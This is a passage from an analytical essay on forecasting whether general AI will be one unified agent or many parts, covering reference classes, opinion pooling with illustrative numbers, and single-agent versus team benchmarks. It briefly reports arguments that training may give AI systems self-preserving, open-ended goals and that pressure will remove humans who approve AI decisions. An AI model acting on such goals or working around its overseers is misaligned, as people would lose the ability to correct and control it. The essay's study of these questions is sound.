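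Drexler allows that a system might act to preserve itself because of reinforcement learning in some environment, training on the writing of people who wanted to live and gain power, a design that stores goals for long periods, or economic pressure on companies. Drexler calls such agency contingent. Training a system to win a game, for example, doesn't train it to want more games. Drexler thinks developers can prevent such agency by changing the training or the design.

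This removes one reason for expecting open-ended goals, but several of the exceptions apply to the leading systems. Developers train models on human writing and then by reinforcement on long tasks, and they compete to sell agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo adds that researchers may prefer a single goal-directed agent even if another approach works equally well, because people think in terms of individuals with goals. Drexler argues persuasively that open-ended goals aren't inevitable, but a forecaster still has to ask how often developers will take the steps that would prevent them.

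Long projects also need something to persist from start to finish. Drexler distinguishes continuity of knowledge from continuity of an individual. The team of agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had continuity of knowledge through its shared notes. A month-long project could work the same way, with no single agent running for the whole month.

Notes may not always be enough. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects general AI to keep learning as it works, so that what it learns in the first half of a problem changes how it thinks in the second. A person who couldn't do this would be like an amnesiac. Most current models don't work this way. In a later issue of the same newsletter, Clark quotes the startup Noeri describing most AI as "trained once and then frozen". Noeri has a commercial interest in that description because it is trying to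 build systems that keep learning after release, but *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also presents frozen models as normal and their stability as an advantage.

If Byrnes is right, copies of a general AI would become different from each other as each learned from its own project, more like individual people. In the sample forecast about 100 month-long projects, they would still count as one model because they share a base. Learning on the job would matter more for the questions about goals and control, since a copy that changes for a month could end up pursuing something its developers never tested.

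### Which parts people design

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers make a system stumble around until it finds structures that produce the right behaviour, and that the developers don't know what those structures are.

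In Byrnes's analogy, engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes argues that search works better than design for finding a program that takes little compute to run but is far too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier is one example, because it has to capture the shapes and colours of trucks and everything else it labels. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, but it works by fairly simple principles, so people write it themselves. Byrnes also points out that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but didn't use an evolutionary search to develop their aeroplane.

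Byrnes admitted one partial exception in 2021. The language model GPT-3 learns, in a sense, as information passes through its 96 layers, and nobody designed that process. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general AI. The exception looks more important now because today's leading general models developed from the same approach.

Each side accurately describes a different part of AI development. People choose the learning algorithm, the data, the rewards and the product, and a search fills in the parameters. People also choose how many models to train and how many copies to run, so engineering is the better comparison for those two questions. A model's goals depend partly on the rewards its developers choose and partly on what the search happens to find. The comparison with evolution is therefore most relevant to goals, as is Ngo's condition that AI should come from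 a semi-random search.

This division could change. Drexler notes that AI systems increasingly help design architectures, adjust training settings, produce training data and evaluate other systems. If an AI system tried thousands of arrangements of models and kept the best, search would also determine the number of models. The search would still favour whatever it was instructed to favour, such as low cost or high accuracy.

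### How training resembles natural selection

Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree. They place processes in a "Darwinian space", with standard biological evolution in one corner and more doubtful cases further away. The most infectious computer viruses survive, for example, but people designed them and many never mutate. Successful empires conquer their neighbours but produce no offspring. On this view, the useful question is which features of natural selection AI training has.

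It does have the tendency to move uphill. Suppose an animal has a trait of size *x* and its fitness is *F*(*x*). Its offspring differ from it by small random amounts with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If each offspring counts in proportion to its fitness, the average change in the trait after one generation is approximately

σ² × *F*′(*x*)/*F*(*x*),

where *F*′ is the slope of the fitness curve. Suppose half the offspring are larger by 0.1 and have a fitness of 1.01, while the other half are smaller by 0.1 and have a fitness of 0.99. The average change is (0.1 × 1.01 − 0.1 × 0.99)/2 = 0.001. The formula gives the same answer, since the variance is 0.01 and the slope is 0.1.

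Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also takes small steps along the slope. But it calculates the slope for every parameter directly, whereas natural selection finds it only through births and deaths. Drexler adds that a failed organism affects evolution only through its absence, while a training program uses a network's mistakes to determine which way to adjust it.

The formula holds for any measure of fitness. The architecture still depends on what the search selects for, as in the simulations by Clune and colleagues.

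### Pope's argument

Pope challenges the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. People who expect one often cite human history, in which civilisation advanced rapidly while brains hardly changed. Pope replies that this rapid advance had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

In most species, what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. Yet brains learn much faster than genes change. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion per generation, while evolution takes one step. Culture let people pass on some of this learning. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, human knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution could add to it.

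AI developers have no such store of wasted learning to release, because they already use most of their computing power for learning and keep the result. To repeat the human case, they would have to create a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more resources than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares the human case to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because their owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents.

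In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, because nearly every precedent has some mechanism that doesn't apply directly to AI. Pope replied in a comment on the post that the two situations in the carmaker example have completely different causal structures, so the outcome of one is no evidence about the other.

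Pope's standard is reasonable when someone can fully explain the precedent, but few explanations are that good. Even Pope's account simplifies the biology, since many animals teach their young and beavers leave dams to the next generation. The standard still helps separate the questions about architecture. Animals have central control largely because each has only one body, so human anatomy is very poor evidence about how many copies of a general AI will run at once. Nobody has an equally clear explanation of why general intelligence and open-ended goals occur together in people, so Pope's argument does not justify dismissing evolution as evidence about goals.

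Pope also attributes the breadth of human ability to culture and science, which gave people more to learn from, rather than to a small change in the brain. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, gives one model a large part of the written record of that culture and science. This again favours a single trained model. Pope thinks that a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, so a correct forecast of the architecture might not help much in predicting the model's goals.

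### Training models to reason at length

When Pope wrote, developers trained language models mainly by pretraining. They have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning and is rewarded if the final answer is right. A reader later suggested in a comment on Pope's post that extremely long reasoning on hard problems more or less meets the conditions for repeating the human case, because the model does a lot of work on its own and the training program scores only the result.

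In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little information such a judgment contains. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, however long the attempt. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a chain of reasoning, and a million for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. The last row of the following table adds a rough equivalent for evolution, based on Pope's count of brain updates and treating whether a person reproduces as one bit.

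| Process | Steps before feedback | Bits per step, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 token | 3 |
| Reinforcement on a chain of reasoning | 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement on a long task | 1 million tokens | 0.000001 |
| Human evolution | 1.2 billion brain updates | 0.000000001 |

Reinforcement on a long task provides about three million times less information per step than pretraining, but only about a thousand times more than evolution, so by this measure the reader has a good point. Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Ord wrote, and a single pass or fail at the end of a day's work is even sparser feedback. The comparison is rough, though, because a token and a brain update are very different things.

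Another comment on Pope's post gives two reasons why the resemblance is limited. Training can adjust a model according to the content of its reasoning, while evolution can't write what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it learned from human writing from one attempt to the next, including a good deal about human values.

By Ord's figures, GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or 30 trillion bits, before any reinforcement learning. If a developer then ran 10 million long attempts at tasks and got a full bit from each, reinforcement would add 10 million bits, three million times less. A few bits can still matter a lot if they determine what a model does with its knowledge. Ord similarly notes that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

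Ord's figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and they assume that each attempt is graded only pass or fail, whereas developers can give partial credit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that the data on scaling up reinforcement learning are thin and that the method has likely become substantially more efficient since the early reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning may also affect how many models developers need. Ord suspects that it produces deep but narrow skills. DeepMind found that training its system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another, and its superhuman Go program couldn't have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Pretraining improved thousands of abilities that developers weren't targeting, whereas reasoning models improved most on the subjects their developers had chosen, such as mathematics and programming. If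 this continues, developers might train a separate version for each profession. Cursor's good results with a general model as planner are evidence against that. Even if developers did specialise, versions with a common base would still count as one model in the sample forecast.

Whether an AI's goals are made as an organism's are or as a machine's are depends a lot on what developers choose to reward. A developer who grades each step of a month-long project decides in detail how the model should work, much as an engineer would. A developer who gives a model a company to run and rewards it only for the final profit lets training determine the methods and some of the aims. Evolution is a much better precedent for the second kind of training.

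## How to combine reference classes, with a worked forecast

If engineering is the better comparison for the number of models and evolution for their goals, a forecaster will want to use both. Using several classes should also reduce error, because each differs from general AI in its own way and their errors should partly cancel. One reader of *Multitudinous outside views* argued in the comments that a group of weak outside views is probably better than a single brittle one. Another complained that the phrase "the outside view" wrongly implies that there is only one.

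A forecaster who uses several classes must decide how much weight to give each, and a sceptic can object that the weights merely hide the choice of a single class. Someone who gives 95 per cent of the weight to a favourite class has more or less chosen that class. Manheim replied to the same readers that weights are better than nothing, but that forecasters need a good model to work out how to use the classes.

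Franklin gives an example that supports Manheim. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are usually pacifists, but he was also a Republican, and Republicans usually aren't. Anyone who knew that Nixon had volunteered for the navy in the Second World War could judge whether he was a pacifist without weighting Quakers against Republicans. Nobody has equally direct evidence about general AI, so forecasters still need weights. Writing the weights down at least lets other people see them and test how much the forecast depends on them.

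### Four illustrative counts

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Humans are the single case for evolution, the count for AI is rounded from the earlier tally, and the other two counts are invented.

| Class | What counts as unified | Unified cases | Probability by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | A general intelligence that is a single agent | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |
| Engineering | A technology with an integrated design | 3 of 20 | 0.18 |
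| Firms | An industry in which one firm does nearly all the work | 2 of 10 | 0.25 |
| AI history | A field whose leading system has one trained model | 7 of 10 | 0.67 |

Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary cases to each count, one unified and one distributed. The imaginary cases matter most for evolution, which has only one real case.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The simplest way to combine the four probabilities is a weighted average, called a linear pool:

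*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, the example gives (0.67 + 0.18 + 0.25 + 0.67)/4, or 0.44. The formula is exactly right if one of the classes is the correct guide to general AI and each weight is the probability that it is that one. It is harder to justify if every class is partly right.

Averaging the forecasts with equal weights guarantees a Brier score at least as good as the average of the separate scores, because the pool's score equals that average minus the variance of the forecasts. In the example the variance is 0.05, so the pool scores 0.05 better than the classes do on average, whether general AI turns out unified or distributed. The pool can still do worse than the best class. If the answer is yes, the pool scores 0.31, while AI history alone would have scored 0.11.

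A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + *w*₂ ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)) + ….

The odds in the example are 2, 0.22, 0.33 and 2. With equal weights, the pooled odds are 0.74, or a probability of 0.42. The two formulas give similar results here because none of the four probabilities is extreme. They would differ a lot with raw frequencies, because the raw frequency for evolution is 100 per cent, and a logarithmic pool that gave it any weight would also be 100 per cent. Laplace's rule prevents this because it never gives a probability of 0 or 1.

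*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that a linear pool can be a fair compromise between people but isn't the best way to use their evidence. One reason is that its result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose a discovery is three times as likely if general AI will be unified as it is otherwise. Updating the linear pool of 0.44 on this discovery gives 0.70, but updating the four probabilities first and then averaging them gives 0.65. The logarithmic pool gives 0.69 in either order.

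Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently. They recommend multiplying when each person has separate evidence. If three climate experts each give an event a probability of 0.9 for unrelated reasons, the combined probability should be higher than 0.9. Multiplying their odds of 9 to 1 gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, assuming the event had a probability of 0.5 before any of them had evidence. Thorn's formula for the Texan philosopher is this method applied to two reference classes.

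In the example, multiplying the odds of the four classes gives 0.30 to 1, or a probability of 0.23. That is about half the average, because multiplying treats engineering and firms as separate pieces of strong evidence against a unified system. Reference classes fall between the two situations that Dietrich and List describe. The record of jet engines is separate from the record of brains, but the same forecaster knows both and applies them to AI using many of the same assumptions. So multiplying probably exaggerates the evidence, and averaging may understate it.

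### How far weights can move the answer

A forecaster might reasonably give AI history more weight because its members are most like general AI. With weights of 0.1 for evolution, 0.2 each for engineering and firms, and 0.5 for AI history, the linear pool rises from 0.44 to 0.49 and the logarithmic pool from 0.42 to 0.47.

Other weights can produce any answer from 0.18, with all the weight on engineering, to 0.67, with all of it on evolution or AI history. Requiring every class to have at least a tenth of the weight narrows the range to 0.29–0.58. A forecaster who wanted a particular answer could still move the forecast most of the way towards it with weights that looked balanced.

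In this example, evolution and AI history have the same probability, so moving weight between them doesn't change the result. If engineering and firms share the remaining weight equally, the linear pool is above a half only when evolution and AI history together have more than about 63 per cent of the weight. Two people who disagree about whether general AI will probably be unified can therefore focus on how much combined weight those two classes deserve.

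### Why equal weights often win

Simple averages have a very good record, which supports weighting every class equally. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the finding that equal weights often beat weights that statisticians have carefully fitted to past errors.

The usual explanation is that fitted weights contain errors of their own. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so the most anyone can gain from better weights is 0.025. But a statistician has to estimate the weights. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), this adds

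var(*ŵ*) × var(*y*₁ − *y*₂)

to the variance, where *ŵ* is the estimated weight and *y*₁ − *y*₂ is the difference between the forecasts. Here the second factor is 2.5, so the gain disappears if the estimated weight is typically wrong by more than 0.1. With normally distributed errors, it would take about 23 past forecasts from each source to do better than that.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) showed that "optimal" weights are not guaranteed to beat equal ones when they have to be estimated. Other researchers put less emphasis on estimation. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a finding by Elliott and Liao that the possible gains from optimal weights can be small even before any estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the original forecasts can easily swamp the effect of different weights.

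These results may not transfer to four classes as different as evolution, engineering, firms and AI history. The research mostly concerns repeated forecasts of one quantity, such as growth or inflation, by methods that are all reasonably good at it. Nobody has a record of how well these four classes predict the architecture of general AI, so we can't fit weights to past accuracy. The alternative to equal weights is therefore to set them by judgment, which these studies didn't test. However, the review recommends a simple average when data are scarce or conditions are changing, and both are true here.

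The equal-weight average also depends on how the forecaster divides the classes. Splitting engineering into machines and software, each with a probability of 0.18, would lower the average from 0.44 to 0.39. Splitting AI history into two classes, each with a probability of 0.67, would instead raise it to 0.49. Economists rarely face this problem, because the forecasts they combine come from separate people or programs.

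Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give an exact condition for equal weights to be best. Equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error if the variance of each forecast's errors, plus their covariances with the errors of all the other forecasts, adds up to the same total for every forecast. In their tests on US stock returns, the condition came close to holding for forecasts one month ahead, while fitted weights did better a year or two ahead. Evolution, with its single case, almost certainly has a larger error variance than AI history, so the condition probably fails for general AI. But a forecaster can't work out from this how much weight to take away from evolution.

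### AI history is part of engineering

People engineer AI systems, so the engineering and AI classes overlap, two of the four. If the 20 technologies in the engineering count included the ten AI fields, at least seven of the 20 would be unified, but only three are. The invented count must therefore leave out most or all of AI. Adding the ten fields brings the count to 10 unified technologies out of 30, and Laplace's rule then gives 0.34 for engineering. The equal-weight average rises to 0.48, but each AI field now affects the average twice.

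A better correction treats other engineering as the starting point for AI history and drops it as a separate class. This uses the formula that Wallmann applied to Austrian smokers. If the rate for other engineering counts as much as ten AI cases, the corrected probability for AI history is

(10 × 0.18 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.44.

If it counts as much as only two cases, the result is 0.61. Averaging the corrected figure with the figures for evolution and firms gives 0.45 under the first assumption and 0.51 under the second.

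Reference classes can have correlated errors even when they share no cases. Human engineers produced the records of both engineering and AI history, so if AI systems take over the engineering, forecasts from both classes could be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the errors of these two classes have a correlation of 0.5, all other pairs are uncorrelated, and every class has the same error variance. By Feng and colleagues' condition, equal weights are no longer best, because each class's error correlations, including its correlation of 1 with itself, add up to 1.5 for engineering and AI history but 1 for evolution and firms. The best weights are 0.2 each for engineering and AI history and 0.3 each for evolution and firms. The linear pool is still 0.44, because each pair contains one high probability and one low one.

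*Forecast combinations* also describes a method that removes one forecast from any pair with highly correlated errors. That would be risky here because the equal-weight average is 0.53 without engineering but 0.37 without AI history. Keeping AI history is easier to defend because it is the narrower class.

### What one case can show

Evolution and AI history both give a probability of 0.67, but the estimate from AI history rests on more cases. If we start from Laplace's assumption that every base rate is equally likely, evolution's one unified case out of one leaves a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 22 and 97 per cent. AI history's seven out of ten narrows this range to between 44 and 86 per cent.

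The result for evolution therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's starting assumption. The next table varies the starting probability in Laplace's rule, which is normally 0.5, while keeping its weight at two observations.

| Starting probability | Evolution | Engineering | Firms | AI history | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
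| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The choice of starting probability changes the estimate based on evolution by 0.40 and the estimate based on engineering by less than 0.06. So if someone uses evolution to estimate a 0.67 probability of a unified agent, that number mostly reflects the starting probability they assumed.

Partial pooling replaces the arbitrary starting point with one taken from the other groups. It combines data rather than finished probabilities. A guide from the statistical software project Stan illustrates it with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Their success rates ranged from 16 to 40 per cent, with an average of 27. A statistician could predict each player's results for the rest of the season from his own record (no pooling) or from the group average (complete pooling). Here, complete pooling gives about a third of the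 squared error of no pooling. But the players weren't identical. Roberto Clemente, who started at 40 per cent, hit 35 per cent after that.

Partial pooling moves each player's rate part of the way towards the average, again by Wallmann's formula. For a group with *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

(*κφ* + *s*)/(*κ* + *n*),

where *φ* is the common average and *κ* is the number of observations it counts for. A statistician estimates both numbers from the groups themselves, and *κ* is larger the more alike they are.

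Four reference classes provide very little information about *κ*, less than eighteen players do, so the forecaster more or less has to choose it. If *κ* is 10 and *φ* is 0.32 (the share of unified cases among all 41), the estimate for evolution falls from 0.67 to 0.38 and the estimate for AI history from 0.67 to 0.51, while those for engineering and firms rise slightly to 0.21 and 0.26. The equal-weight average falls to 0.34.

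This correction goes too far, because it treats brains, machines and industries as similar members of one group. Extending the engineering list to 200 technologies, with the same share of unified ones, would lower the common average to 0.18 and the estimate for evolution to 0.26 without adding any evidence about brains. Partial pooling makes more sense within a class, where the groups are more alike. For example, a forecaster could use it to combine speech recognition, translation and other AI fields if each had a record of several successive systems.

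For evolution, it is probably more honest to show how the answer changes with the starting probability, as in the table, or to give the class a small weight. With a weight of 0.1, changing its starting probability from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the linear pool by only 0.04.

### One pool for each question

The most serious problem with the example is that it averages counts about different events, while pooling formulas are for probabilities of the same event. The count for evolution is about agents, the one for engineering is about how closely parts fit together, the one for firms is about control, and the one for AI history is about trained models. The average of 0.44 is therefore not the probability of any event that a panel of judges could check, and changing the weights can't fix this.

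Each of the four questions about architecture needs its own pool, with counts that match the question. For the number of trained models, a forecaster might use only AI history and engineering, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a linear pool of 0.57. The invented count for firms is relevant only to control, where it gives 0.25 by itself. The count for evolution is relevant to goals, though a person being a single agent answers only part of that question. Averaging these results would be a mistake, because a general AI could easily have one model and several owners.

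Pooling probabilities separately for logically connected questions can produce contradictory results. Dietrich and List show that linear pooling guarantees consistent probabilities only if each source has the same weight for every event.

| | Source A | Source B | Weights (A, B) | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.42 |
| One model and one owner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.66 |

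Each source is consistent, but the pooled probabilities are impossible, since a system can't be more likely to have one model and one owner than to have one model. Forecasters can avoid this by pooling only the probabilities for the basic questions and then calculating the combinations from them. If one model has a probability of 0.57 and one owner has 0.25, the probability of both must be between 0 and 0.25. To narrow that range, the forecaster has to say how strongly the two are connected; if they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.14.

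### When to report a range

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude that no pooling method suits every occasion. One option they discuss is to report an interval that covers everyone's probabilities, much as Kyburg and Teng's rule does for the Texan philosopher. For the four classes in the example, the interval would be 0.18 to 0.67.

An interval that wide includes forecasts hardly anyone would defend, such as one based on engineering alone. A forecaster can get a more useful range by varying each disputed choice within limits they can justify. In the example, giving every class at least a tenth of the weight produced a range of 0.29 to 0.58. With equal weights, changing the starting probability, correcting for overlap and using partial pooling all gave results inside that range. Multiplying the odds gave 0.23, so someone who considered the four classes separate evidence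 would need to extend the range downwards.

This range shows how much the answer depends on the forecaster's choices. It isn't a confidence interval, and the right probability could fall outside it if all the classes are biased in the same direction.

A single number is enough if the forecast will only receive a Brier score. If the true probability is anywhere between 0.29 and 0.58, reporting the middle of that range worsens the score by at most about 0.02 on average, compared with reporting the true probability. A range is more useful when the classes disagree, nobody has a record of the classes' past errors, and a decision depends on the forecast. Forecasters can also report both, using the number for scoring and the range for decisions.

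To check whether a decision changes within the range, first find the probability at which the two options are equally good. Suppose a safety organisation could spend 1 million dollars on a tool for monitoring networks of AI agents with different owners. The tool would be worth 4 million if general AI is distributed in this way and nothing if one organisation controls it. If the probability of unified control is *p*, the expected gain in millions is

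4(1 − *p*) − 1,

which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.75. If the range for this question were also 0.29 to 0.58, the organisation should build the tool. It wouldn't need to settle the weights, because even the full interval from 0.18 to 0.67 is below 0.75.

If the tool cost 2 million, the break-even probability would be 0.5, which is inside the range, so the weights would affect the decision. Building the tool would gain 0.84 million on average if *p* is 0.29 and lose 0.32 million if *p* is 0.58. Better evidence about the weights would therefore be worth paying for. If the organisation would otherwise build the tool, more research could save it at most 0.32 million on average, so it shouldn't spend more than that on improving the forecast for this decision.

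## Whether one agent or many parts does the work better

A forecaster who relies on a precedent assumes that the reasons one agent or many parts worked better in that case also apply to AI. Having a single body favours central control in animals, and needing years of training makes people specialise, but neither has a clear equivalent in software that can be copied. Researchers can now compare the alternatives directly by having a model do the same task alone and in a team.

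### Work that resists splitting

Ngo's causal argument for one system, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that many complex tasks, such as writing an essay about a difficult idea, don't divide into separate parts, and that most tasks draw on the same faculties. Ngo adds that people pick up new tasks quickly. A system that could do the same wouldn't need retraining for each job. Ngo thinks such a system would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers already worry about, rather than a service.

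Drexler expects little demand for a single unified system, because coordinated services could do large tasks just as well or better. He argues that a complex task has distinct parts however it is done, so a single opaque system would have to recreate them internally, where nobody could inspect them. That makes services preferable for safety, but it doesn't show that they would perform as well. The parts of one network can exchange thousands of numbers at every step, while separate agents usually have to summarise what they know in a message.

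Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much splitting can speed up a job. If a share *f* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* agents divide the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*).

If a fifth of a project has to happen in sequence, a thousand agents finish it only about five times as fast as one. If the sequential share is 1 per cent, they finish it 91 times as fast. Ngo and Drexler can each be right about some tasks, and they disagree partly about how large the sequential share is for most other tasks.

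### Agents that choose what to learn from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen applies Amdahl's law to people who approve an AI's decisions. If a person's approval takes up half the time a trading program needs to act, improving the program can't make trading more than twice as fast. As the program improves, its owner gains more by removing the person. Something similar happened in chess played by teams of people and programs. Grandmasters chose most of the moves at first, but from around 2007 these teams increasingly lost because of human errors, including misclicks.

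Ngo expects the same pressure in companies. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice has no reason to stay, and the owners might then give the whole system a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose their own data and decide how much computation to use on it. Suppose a program can take 100 measurements to estimate two quantities, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 for the first quantity and 3 for the second. The variances of its two estimates add up to 0.20 if it measures each quantity 50 times, but 0.16 if it measures the first 25 times and the second 75 times. With the same 1:3 split, it needs only 80 measurements to match the total variance of 100 split equally.

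Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. But Gwern's idea of agency is very broad. It includes attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, so even Drexler's translation service would count as partly an agent. Language models also acquired most of their general knowledge from text that developers had chosen for them. Gwern's argument is therefore good evidence that general AI will act rather than only display advice, but not that it will have open-ended goals or run as a single unit.

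### 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of the nine on two more. For each model and benchmark they compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers together.
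- In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, assigned the work and checked it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debated with each other.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct contact between the other agents.

With the single agent, that makes 5 × (4 × 9 + 2 × 8) = 260 configurations.

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens per attempt. A team had to use some of that budget for its messages, while a single agent could use all of it on the task.

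| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Over all the benchmarks and types of team, the average change was close to zero.

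The top and bottom rows fit Ngo's argument about splitting. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about a company, another its official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In *Minecraft*, a single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

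Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Without one, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. This was a small trial on one benchmark, but it gives little support to the idea that a patchwork AGI would gain much from combining different models.

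### Where 45 per cent comes from

Kim and colleagues drew a practical rule from these results. Adding agents helps if a single agent succeeds on less than about 45 per cent of the tasks, and makes things worse if it succeeds on more. The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. The two terms that determine it are

0.040*a* − 0.236*Pa*,

where *a* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The terms cancel when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 per cent. But their single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time on average, so a point above the average should be slightly higher than that.

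The threshold is also very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient also stops being statistically significant after a correction for all the results coming from six benchmarks.

How well a task splits into parts seems to matter at least as much as how good a single agent is at it. Single agents were about equally weak at financial analysis, web research and command-line work, but teams made a large difference only in finance.

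If the rule did extend to the sample forecast about 100 month-long projects, teamwork would probably not determine when a system first passes. To pass, a system has to complete 90 of the 100 projects. Even with the largest gain in the study, 81 per cent, a team would reach 90 only if a single agent could complete about 50, and at that level the rule predicts that a team would do worse than the single agent. So the underlying model would have to become good enough to pass more or less alone.

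The study compared success at equal computation, which limits how far this reasoning applies. If a team reached the same result sooner by using more computation, its speed would not count in its favor. Yet a company with a deadline can give a thousand agents a thousand times as many tokens as one agent, and finishing early may be worth the cost.

### Agents that serve customers

The benchmarks in that study did not involve a customer. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45 per cent rule in October on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model played the customer and revealed information gradually. The team had three agents, all running the same model. One planned and talked to the customer, another read and changed the database, and the third advised on company policy. The team could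 write five or six times as many tokens as a single agent typically used.

Thirteen combinations of model and business passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. In the 12 combinations that Yang and Shi used for their main analysis, the team trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. The rule clearly predicted a gain in only two cases. The team succeeded on 19.3 per cent of tasks in one, compared with 32.7 per cent for the single agent, and on 12.0 per cent in the other, compared with 34.0 per cent.

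About a third of the team's conversations ended because it ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of those two cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other. The rule predicted the direction correctly in 10 of the 12 cases where it made a clear prediction. Always predicting a win for the single agent would have been correct in all 12.

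A simple test of whether teams lose their value as models improve can mislead. The gain from teamwork is the team's score minus the single agent's, so a lucky score for the single agent makes the gain look smaller. If the true gain were the same everywhere and luck accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in single agents' scores, the measured gain would still appear to fall by 0.2 points for every extra point the single agent scored. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on the other two businesses. The gain then fell by 0.41 points per point of ability, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68, so it is still unclear whether teams lose their value as models improve.

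A serious flaw in the team also limits the result. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when ordered to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90 per cent in advance. A late fix raised the figure to 72 per cent in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the full experiment.

The researchers gave a single agent the same planning and reviewing routine as the team, with the same token limit. It performed about as well as the ordinary single agent in all three cases tested, and beat the team in both cases where the rule had predicted that the team would do better. So the extra planning doesn't explain the team's losses. They might be due to the division of work or to the missing tool descriptions, which this single agent could see.

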